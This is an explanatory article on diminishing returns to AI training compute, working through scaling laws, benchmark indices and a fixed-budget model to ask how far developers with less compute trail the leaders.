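# Diminishing returns to AI training compute and the gap between leading and following developers

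## Training compute, leaders and followers

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make an AI model, and it varies enormously between developers. More compute makes better models, but with diminishing returns, since each additional unit improves a model less than the one before. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute may therefore trail by much less than the difference in compute suggests. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) set out this reasoning mathematically and argued that models with small budgets will approach the performance of the best ones even if the leading companies keep multiplying their spending. They presented this conclusion as contrary to the prevailing intuition. It bears on how long any company or country can expect to hold a lead in AI.

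### What a training run is, and how large runs have become

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives text from a very large collection and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as building a predictor of a huge body of data. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan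 (2026), models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants in this stage.

Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used in both stages. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at six operations per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That fits the estimate of just under 10^25 FLOP from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a large public database of training runs.

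Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware used. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 performs at most about 3 × 10^14 operations a second. If the chips sustained a third of that, the run used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of today's chips. By Transformer's comparison, one ordinary laptop would take 30 million years to do it.

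xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its successor, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any model in Epoch AI's published summary. According to the same summary, the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The growth has not been smooth. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI found that the stages after pretraining gave a better return at the time.

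These figures are mostly outside estimates, since developers treat them as trade secrets. In a rare disclosure in December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports the statement, which covers some models that advanced the frontier of capability. The compute total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

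Here, the "leader" is the developer with the most training compute at a given time, who does not necessarily have the best model. A "follower" is any developer with less training compute. The compute ratio is the leader's training compute divided by the follower's, so the ratio is 10 for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

Besides training, developers use many of their chips to run finished models for customers (inference) and to do research experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates these uses separately for the largest developers. This section covers compute for training, not inference, so a follower that can train a good model might still lack the chips to serve it to many users. The compute for a single training run also leaves out the experiments needed to work out how to do it. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop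 than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

### Loss and the scaling law

The standard measure for pretraining is loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the true next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. The model's loss is the average over many tokens. Some researchers use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

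OpenAI published its own loss figures in November 2026, measured on a sample of its internal code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and the losses of its models have since fallen below 0.8. These figures mean little when compared with those from other series. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that changing the test text or the way it is split into tokens changes the score.

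No amount of compute brings the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After the words "my sister's name is", even a perfect predictor can only assign probabilities to many possible names. The loss that a perfect predictor would still have is called the irreducible loss. The rest of a model's loss is the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can remove. Nobody knows exactly how large the irreducible loss is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among the difficulties that Pachocki concedes in using loss to set limits on AI development.

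To find out how loss depends on compute, researchers train a series of models of different sizes, plot the results and fit a curve. The fitted formula is a scaling law. In words, the reducible loss shrinks by a constant fraction each time compute grows by a constant factor. In symbols:

L(C) = L0 + A·C^(-α)

C is the training compute in FLOP, and L(C) is the loss of a model trained with that compute divided optimally between more parameters and more data. L0 is the irreducible loss. A sets the scale of the reducible loss, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues use L0 = 1.7, A = 1070 and α = 0.155, values from earlier fits. With that exponent, a tenfold increase in compute leaves about 70% of the reducible loss. The next tenfold increase takes ten times as much additional compute and again leaves about 70% of what remained. The constants depend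 on the kind of data and the methods used.

Charts of training compute use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, because training runs differ so much in size. Grok 4's run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 2.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger than a run of 10^24 FLOP. On a linear axis tall enough for Grok 4, the smaller run would stand at 0.2% of the height, too low to distinguish from zero. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots Epoch AI's data on a logarithmic axis, where each unit is a tenfold increase and exponential growth appears as a straight line. This axis also suits the scaling law, which depends on ratios of compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute sits one unit below the leader whether the two runs are 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP or 10^26 and 10^27.

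### Three sources of effective compute

Raw FLOP leave out improvements in method. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, a run of 10^25 FLOP now achieves what 2 × 10^25 did before. Effective compute takes this into account. Let S be the money a developer spends on a run, h the number of operations a dollar buys, and a the accumulated gain from better methods and data since a chosen base year. Then

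training compute C = S·h, and effective compute E = S·h·a.

Each developer pays for its own training compute. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) reports that a decade ago the most expensive training run on record cost less than a million dollars, while today's most expensive run costs hundreds of millions. Part of the increase paid for longer runs, which use the same chips for more days and which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A company's total compute budget is far larger than the cost of any one run. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) puts Anthropic's spending on all compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

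When a new generation of chips performs more operations per dollar, h rises for every developer that can buy them, with no effort on the follower's part. Algorithmic progress is only partly shared. Methods published in papers or released code raise a for everyone, while those a company keeps to itself raise it only for that company.

The ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's is the ratio of their spending, times the ratio of the compute they get per dollar, times the ratio of their algorithmic gains. If both have access to the same hardware and methods, at the same prices, the last two ratios equal 1 and the gap depends only on spending. Gundlach and colleagues assume this in their model. They also assume that the leader's spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, hardware improves 1.4-fold, and algorithms improve 2.8-fold, though estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely.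 At these rates, the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, while that of a follower whose budget stays at $1,000 grows 3.9-fold.

### The follower argument

With these pieces in place, the case for expecting followers to stay close runs as follows.

1. Returns to training compute are concave: each added unit buys less capability than the one before.
2. A given compute ratio therefore buys the leader only a small capability gap.
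3. Hardware and methods improve for everyone, so followers advance even on flat budgets.
4. Followers also learn from leaders, through published methods, through the proof that a result is possible, and by training on the outputs of leaders' models.

Therefore followers stay close to leaders.

Premises 1 and 2 concern the size of the gap at a given moment, while premises 3 and 4 concern how quickly a follower reaches a level the leader has already reached. If premises 3 and 4 hold, followers could stay close to the leader even if premises 1 and 2 are false, but any of the four could be false.

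The evidence for diminishing returns is good where the scaling law applies. In a 2023 illustration from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. A billion dollars would raise it only to about 80%, and a trillion to 90%. But the law describes how well models predict a fixed body of text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their model holds for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily, or on data the systems generate themselves.

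In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Their chart plots loss against release date, so it combines the effects of larger training runs and better methods and cannot show whether a unit of compute now reduces loss by more than it used to. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, which would be consistent with diminishing returns to compute.

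Diminishing returns to compute don't guarantee that a follower will be close behind the leader. Suppose a score rises by 50 points with every tenfold increase in compute. Returns are diminishing, but a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute still trails by 50 points, which may be a large gap. Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that on OpenAI's chart, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. A follower could therefore match a leader's loss and still be years behind in what its models can do.

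Premise 3 depends on open markets and open research, and neither is assured. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Hardware progress elsewhere may be of little use to developers who must depend on such sites. Developers can also keep their methods private. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although Anthropic cannot see their data. When outside evaluators examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said the material "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

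That reason also supports premise 4, because a secret is worth keeping only if rivals could use it. Followers can also learn from a leader without its consent. Larsen and colleagues warn that unused advances in method can leak or be stolen. But the premise fails to the extent that leaders keep their best work to themselves. For example, OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model, and a follower cannot train on the outputs of a model it cannot query.

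## What concave returns mean for a developer with a tenth of the compute

Suppose a leader and a follower use the same methods and data, but the leader always has ten times as much training compute. Over the years, their training runs might grow from 10^24 and 10^23 FLOP to 10^27 and 10^26. (The next section covers the case where the leader's budget grows faster than the follower's.) According to premise 2 of the follower argument, this ratio produces only a small capability gap because returns are concave. But concavity alone doesn't even determine whether the gap grows or shrinks as both developers scale up, which depends on how capability rises with the logarithm of compute.

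### The gap at a fixed compute ratio

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of the leader's training compute, so that x is 24 for a run of 10^24 FLOP, and let Q(x) be the score of a model trained with that much compute. A tenth of the compute is one unit less on this scale. The follower therefore scores Q(x − 1), and the capability gap is

G(x) = Q(x) − Q(x − 1).

On a chart with a logarithmic axis for compute, the gap is the height that the curve climbs in the one unit between the follower and the leader. As both developers scale up, they move to the right together, and the gap changes at the rate

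G′(x) = Q′(x) − Q′(x − 1),

which is the steepness of the curve at the leader's position minus its steepness at the follower's. The outcome depends on how the curve bends:

- If the curve is a straight line, it is equally steep at both positions, and the gap stays constant.
- If the curve flattens as compute grows, it is less steep at the leader's position, and the gap shrinks. In CSET's illustration with AI-written programs, a tenfold larger budget adds 10 points to the pass rate at first, then 5, then a little over 3 per step.
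- If the curve steepens, the gap grows.

The same result follows without a logarithmic axis. The gap is the capability that the leader gets from its last 90% of compute, from C/10 to C. When both developers scale up tenfold, this range becomes ten times as large. If each FLOP in it now adds a tenth as much capability as before, the gap stays the same. The gap therefore narrows only if the return to an added FLOP falls by more than 90% for every tenfold increase in compute. If the return falls by less than that, returns are still diminishing, but the gap widens.

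| Score as a function of compute | Return to an added FLOP after a tenfold increase in compute | Effect on the tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| C^0.3 | 20% of what it was | doubles |
| log10 C | 10% of what it was | stays the same |
| −C^(-0.155), the form that loss takes | 7% of what it was | falls by 30% |

All three functions are concave in compute, and on an ordinary chart all three would look like steeply diminishing returns.

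### Concave in compute and concave in log compute

The follower argument does not account for a function like C^0.3, where returns to compute diminish but the gap between leader and follower still grows. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 100. Then 10^25 FLOP gives about 200, 10^26 about 400 and 10^27 about 800. The step from 10^26 to 10^27 takes a hundred times as much added compute as the step from 10^24 to 10^25, but yields only four times the gain. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute trails by about 50 points when the leader is at 10^24, 100 when the leader is at 10^25, and 400 when the leader is at 10^27. Because 10^0.3 is almost exactly 2, the follower always has about half the leader's score, so the gap grows as the leader's score grows.

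Returns are concave in compute whenever the slope of the curve on the logarithmic chart rises less than tenfold per tenfold increase in compute. The gap shrinks only if the returns are also concave in log compute, which means that the slope must fall. Many curves have a slope that rises, but less than tenfold, so returns diminish while the gap grows. These include C raised to any power between 0 and 1.

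At least one prominent measure, METR's time horizon, may lie in that range. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which the time horizon rises as a power of training compute, although some of the data behind them are imputed from benchmark scores. A later section covers which measures behave this way and which of them matter.

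### The gap in loss

Pretraining loss is the best-studied case of diminishing returns to training compute. Lower loss is better, so the gap here is the follower's loss minus the leader's. The figures below compare a leader with a follower that has a tenth of its compute, using the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, L = 1.7 + 1070·C^(-0.155). The figures in brackets are the reducible part of each loss.

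| Leader's compute (FLOP) | Follower's compute (FLOP) | Leader's loss | Follower's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 10^21 | 2.116 (0.416) | 2.295 (0.595) | 0.179 |
| 10^23 | 10^22 | 1.991 (0.291) | 2.116 (0.416) | 0.125 |
| 10^24 | 10^23 | 1.904 (0.204) | 1.991 (0.291) | 0.087 |
| 10^25 | 10^24 | 1.843 (0.143) | 1.904 (0.204) | 0.061 |
| 10^26 | 10^25 | 1.800 (0.100) | 1.843 (0.143) | 0.043 |
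| 10^27 | 10^26 | 1.770 (0.070) | 1.800 (0.100) | 0.030 |

The gap falls by 30% from each row to the next. Since loss is the average of −ln p, a gap of 0.179 means that the leader's model gives the correct next token a probability about 20% higher than the follower's model does, on a geometric average. At a gap of 0.030, it is 3% higher.

However, the follower's reducible loss is 1.43 times the leader's in every row, because 10^0.155 is 1.43. The difference shrinks because both developers have less reducible loss left, and the follower would still need ten times its compute to match the leader. Whether the difference or the ratio is the better description depends on how much harm the remaining errors do. A difference of 0.03 is trivial if they are mostly harmless, but having 43% more of them may matter a good deal if they include the mistakes that spoil long pieces of work.

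How fast the gap shrinks depends on the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues also mention an older scaling law with an exponent of 0.057, under which the gap would fall by only 12% with each tenfold increase in compute. The lower rows of the table are also extrapolations, since the constants were fitted to training runs much smaller than 10^27 FLOP.

### From loss to test scores

Most people judge models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a maximum score of 100%. Researchers have often found that these scores follow an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Scores stay near the minimum for small models, then rise, then flatten near the maximum. In 2024 Owen fitted such curves to results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. The same year, Ruan, Maddison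 and Hashimoto transformed scores on several benchmarks to straighten the sigmoids, and found that the main factor common to those scores rises linearly with log compute.

Fogelson and colleagues suggest a reason for the curve's shape. If a correct answer needs T correct tokens in a row and R is the model's reducible loss, the chance of getting each token right is roughly e^(-R), and the chance of getting the whole answer right is e^(-RT). This assumes that the tokens are independent, which they are not in real answers, but it shows how the score depends on the loss.

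If answers are five tokens long and the reducible losses are those in the table, the expected scores at each power of ten from 10^21 to 10^27 FLOP are 5%, 12%, 23%, 36%, 49%, 61% and 71%. A follower with a tenth of the compute trails by 7 points when the leader is at 10^22 FLOP, by 13 points at 10^24 or 10^25, and by 10 points at 10^27. As the leader goes from 10^22 to 10^25, the gap in loss between the two models falls by two-thirds, but the gap in their scores nearly doubles. On a measure with a floor and a ceiling, a fixed compute ratio can give a gap that first grows and then shrinks, and the follower looks furthest behind in the middle of the curve.

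Newer data support the sigmoid, with qualifications. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. They estimated the score that the top 2% of models reach at each level of pretraining compute, after any further training by their developers. A sigmoid predicted the results of later models about as well as a more flexible curve. At 10^24 FLOP, the attainable score was 83% on an instruction-following test but 54% on the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark. The same follower would therefore be on a different part of the curve for each test.

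On four of Zhang and colleagues' six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period's models also fit the next period's models well. On mathematics, the attainable score at a given level of compute kept rising, so better methods were raising the whole curve. They also found that among base models, which have had only pretraining, larger ones often score below smaller ones. The curve describes what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute, but it is a poor guide to how any two particular models compare.

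Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied how compute affects scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025. After controlling for developer and release period, they estimate that ten times the compute multiplies a model's odds (the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones) by 2.2, which is an increase of 0.79 in the natural logarithm of the odds. The estimated ratio between the leader's odds and the follower's is the same whatever their scores.

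A fixed gap in log-odds becomes a smaller gap in percentage points as scores approach 100%. If the leader scores 50%, the follower scores 31%. If the leader scores 90%, the follower scores 80%, and if the leader scores 99%, the follower scores 98%. Someone who saw only the last pair of scores might conclude that the follower had almost caught up, although the compute ratio and the odds ratio are the same in all three cases.

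Models also differ widely in how efficiently they turn compute into scores. After allowing for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A developer with a tenth of the compute could make up the difference with one unusually good training run, or fall much further behind with a bad one.

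### The Rosetta Stone estimate

A single benchmark can compare only models of roughly similar ability. Very weak models all score near zero on it, and very strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined many benchmarks into one scale, much as an examiner might compare pupils who had sat different exams. Their method gives each model a capability K, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and assumes that

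score = 1 / (1 + e^(-s(K − D))).

A model whose capability (K) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) scores 50%, and the slope (s) sets how quickly scores change around that point. A computer searches for the values of K, D and s that best reproduce the known scores. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and included only models with results on at least four benchmarks. It did not use training compute or release dates. A scale of this kind has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, has a capability of 2.65.

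To see what compute contributes, they compared models made in the same way but of different sizes. Three families of Meta's Llama models had enough data, with four models in each. Within each family they fitted a straight line,

K = k·ln C + b,

where b stands for the quality of the methods. The slope k came out at 0.18 for the first Llama models, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168. This is the gain per unit of the natural logarithm. A tenfold increase in compute is 2.303 such units, so it adds 0.168 × 2.303, or about 0.39. Across the three families the range is 0.28 to 0.46.

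The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.05 on the same scale. Ten times the compute therefore gives a gain of a little over a third of that step, so a follower's disadvantage is noticeable but not severe. When Ho and colleagues fitted one line to every model with a known training compute, they got a steeper slope of 0.22, which would raise the gain to about half the step. They expect this estimate to be too high, because models with more compute also tend to be newer and use better methods.

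On the family-based slope, compute alone would have had to grow about 500-fold to produce the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5's training compute was about a fifth of Grok 4's, which would make it around 10^26 FLOP, or five times GPT-4's. A fivefold increase would raise the score by 0.27, a quarter of the actual improvement, so the rest must have come from better methods and data. Grok 4 scored 2.51, slightly below GPT-5, despite its fivefold advantage in compute. The estimate of 0.39 is how much a tenfold shortfall in compute lowers the score when everything else is equal, which is rarely the case between rival developers.

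The straight line is also an assumption, and four models per family are too few to test it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the true relationship might not be linear. They also could not tell whether better methods raise b, which helps all developers equally, or k, which helps developers more the more compute they have. If better methods raise k, the same tenfold difference in compute would produce a larger gap each year.

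### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated score based on the same approach, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the same formula with capability, difficulty and slope, but the current version estimates a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. The index includes only models with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near the floor or ceiling carry little information. As before, the fit makes no assumption about compute. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

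The practical effect of one ECI point depends on the test. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 has an ECI of 126.2, about 24 points below GPT-5. If tenfold compute is worth 37% of that gap, as in the Rosetta Stone estimate, it is worth about 9 ECI points. If the leader's model scored 50% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a follower's model 9 points lower would be expected to score about 33% on WeirdML and 13% on ARC-AGI.

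The index also lets us check whether the line is straight. Meta trained all its Llama 2 models on the same amount of text, so the 70-billion-parameter model used ten times the compute of the 7-billion one, and it scores 15 points higher. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds 10 points for nearly nine times the compute, and going from 70 to 405 billion adds 3.5 points for nearly six times. Per tenfold increase in compute, the gains are about 15, 11 and 5 points, which is consistent with a flattening curve.

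This is only a hint, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for the smallest Llama 3.1 model runs from 104 to 121, which is wider than any of the differences being compared. Meta also enlarged the models within a family without training them on more text, so returns should fall off faster than they would for a developer that increased both. Ho and colleagues found their lowest slope in the same family and could not explain it.

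### Why "percent behind" means nothing on such a scale

Percentage gaps between models' capability scores are meaningless because the zero of each scale is an arbitrary choice. Temperatures in Celsius have the same problem, since a day at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 10. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150, which would put GPT-4 16% behind. On the Rosetta Stone scale, they score 1.60 and 2.65, which would put it 40% behind. If Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, the ranking and all the differences would be the same, but GPT-4 would appear to be 48% behind.

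Epoch AI accordingly warns in its *FAQ* that absolute values of the index are meaningless, while differences between models can be compared. The index has no maximum, and in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. One can therefore say that a follower trails by 9 points, or by a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but not that it has 94% of the leader's capability. Saying that the follower had half the leader's score made sense with C^0.3 because a score of zero there meant no capability.

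Even the claim that equal differences are equally impressive depends on the choice of formula. Ho and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores just as well. A different formula would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, so a line that looked straight against log compute might then curve. It is therefore hard to tell from an index alone whether the tenfold gap is constant, because the answer depends partly on the formula used to build the index.

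### Ord and Gwern on diminishing returns

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the scaling laws are evidence of very poor returns. One of his examples is a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model, in which scores in a mathematics competition rise in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic scale. This means each equal gain in score required multiplying compute by the same factor. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor, and in most fields people would expect 70 times the resources to bring a visible improvement.

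Ord calls the scaling laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling". One example Ord gives is OpenAI's 2020 law, in which loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed by a constant factor each year, but Ord thinks it doesn't change how steeply that amount rises with accuracy.

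The figure of a million is so large partly because the 2020 law describes total loss, which includes a part that no amount of compute can remove. Under the newer law in the table above, halving only the reducible loss takes about 88 times the compute, which is still a large increase.

Steeply diminishing returns don't by themselves show that followers stay close. Ord's accuracy rises as C^0.05, so the absolute gap grows with compute, as it does for C^0.3. A follower with a tenth of the compute always has 89% of the leader's accuracy, and the absolute gap grows by 12% each time both developers' compute rises tenfold. On the o1 chart, where the line is straight, the gap would be constant until scores neared the ceiling. Ord's argument does establish that a lead is expensive. Ord also allows that the financial value of better models may rise much faster than their technical scores, in which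 case a small technical lead could still be worth the price.

Two months earlier, the pseudonymous writer Gwern had given a different view of diminishing returns in a comment on the economist Scott Sumner's Econlib article, *The importance of diminishing returns*. Sumner had argued that someone who has read a hundred economics textbooks does not know ten times as much economics as someone who has read ten, and that language models would face the same problem with more data. He quoted a report that three leading companies, including OpenAI, were disappointed with their new models.

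Gwern replied that this was true but not news. Returns had diminished from the start, researchers had measured by how much, and developers used those measurements to plan their models. Returns to computing in general had also diminished, even as computing became far more important to the world. A model that did worse than the fitted law predicted would be news. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, an entry in Gwern's blog index, defines the term in the same way.

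Gwern listed some of the things the rumours of late 2024 could have meant. A model might have predicted text less well than the scaling law implied. It might have had only ten times GPT-4's compute, when earlier generations had jumped by closer to a hundred, so modest gains were to be expected. Or it might have predicted text as well as it should have without scoring better on benchmarks, or scored better without seeming more useful to its users. Each would have had different implications for further scaling.

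Ord and Gwern hardly disagree about the facts, since Ord also describes the laws as smooth and long-lasting. But Gwern's test matters for followers because the gaps in the loss table hold only while both developers are on the fitted curve, and the leader is the first to reach any point where the curve fails. The follower will trail by less than the table shows if training runs of 10^27 FLOP do worse than the law predicts while runs of 10^26 still follow it, and by more if the largest runs make possible a new method that does not work at a smaller scale.

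Outsiders can't easily test today whether a company's newest models are above the old curve, below it or on a new one. The test requires the loss and the training compute of the same models, and developers mostly keep their compute figures secret.

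## When the leader's budget keeps growing faster

The compute ratio stays fixed only if the follower's spending grows as fast as the leader's. Many developers can't keep up that pace. A university group, for example, may have much the same budget every year while the largest companies multiply theirs. Gundlach and colleagues model the extreme case, in which the follower's budget never grows and the compute ratio rises without limit. In their model, the follower still catches up eventually, as measured by loss.

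### A $1,000 budget against exponential growth

The follower always has $1,000 to spend on a training run, which buys about 10^20 FLOP at the start. The leader also starts with $1,000, but its budget grows 3.57-fold each year. Gundlach and colleagues got this figure from the training compute of the largest models, which grew about fivefold a year from 2010 to 2022. They divided 5 by 1.4, the yearly improvement factor for hardware, to get the growth in spending.

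With the shared gains from hardware and algorithms, the follower's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. If both start with compute C0, the scaling law gives the gap in loss after t years:

ΔL(t) = A·(3.92^t·C0)^(-α) − A·(14^t·C0)^(-α)

Both models have the same irreducible loss, so it cancels out. Their reducible losses both start at 0.85, then the follower's falls by 19% a year and the leader's by 34%.

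| Years | Leader's budget | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 2 | $12,700 | 0.556 | 0.375 | 0.181 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

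At first both developers have plenty of reducible loss left, and the leader removes it faster, so the gap grows. Later the leader has almost none left, while the follower still removes 19% of its own each year, so the gap shrinks. The gap can't exceed the follower's reducible loss, because the leader can't go below the irreducible loss. By year 10 the follower has only 0.102 left, so the leader can't be further ahead than that, however much it spends.

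### When the gap peaks

To find the peak, write the two losses as decaying exponentials. Let p = α·ln 3.92 = 0.212 and q = α·ln 14 = 0.409. Then

ΔL(t) = 0.85·(e^(-pt) − e^(-qt)).

The gap stops growing when both losses are falling by the same amount per year, which happens when p·e^(-pt) = q·e^(-qt). Solving for t gives

t = ln(q/p) / (q − p) = ln(q/p) / (α·ln 3.57) = 0.658 / 0.197 = 3.3 years.

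By then the leader spends 3.57^3.3, or about 70 times as much as the follower. (The paper calls this moment an inflection point, but it is the maximum. The gap shrinks fastest at twice that time, after 6.7 years.)

C0 does not appear in the result, so the gap peaks 3.3 years after a budget was enough to train a state-of-the-art model, whatever its size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that $1,000 was enough in 2017, which puts the peak for that budget around 2020. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, so a developer still on that budget would have been furthest behind in the early to mid 2020s. Each tenfold increase in budget delays the peak by 1.8 years and makes it a little under half as high.

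When the gap in loss starts to narrow depends on the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, not on how the leader reached that ratio. At these growth rates, the gap widens until the ratio reaches 70 and narrows afterwards. If a follower on a fixed budget has a tenth of the leader's compute, the gap will therefore grow for another year and a half.

### How much the result depends on the numbers

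The exponent has the largest effect on timing. With the older value of 0.057, from OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, the formula gives a peak after 9.1 years (the paper rounds this to about 10), when the leader is spending about 100,000 times as much as the follower. The maximum gap is 24% of the starting reducible loss with either exponent, but the gap grows and shrinks more slowly with a smaller one. It falls to half its peak about 9 years after the start with an exponent of 0.155, compared with 25 years with 0.057.

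Gundlach and colleagues also varied the leader's spending in three ways and found that none made much difference in the long run, a result the formula explains.

- **Faster or slower growth.** If the leader's spending only doubles each year, the gap peaks at 0.13. If it grows tenfold each year, the gap peaks at 0.30. By year 10 the two gaps are 0.07 and 0.10, because the follower's own reducible loss limits both.
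- **A head start.** Suppose the leader begins with 100 times the follower's budget. The gap starts at 0.43 and falls from the first day, since the ratio is already above 70. In year 10 it is 0.095, compared with 0.088 without the head start.
- **Stalled investment.** The leader's spending might stop growing after five years, for lack of energy or training data. The ratio then stays at 580, and the gap in year 10 is 0.064 instead of 0.088.

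In the third case, the follower gains only a little from the stall, because most of the later narrowing of the gap comes from the follower's own progress.

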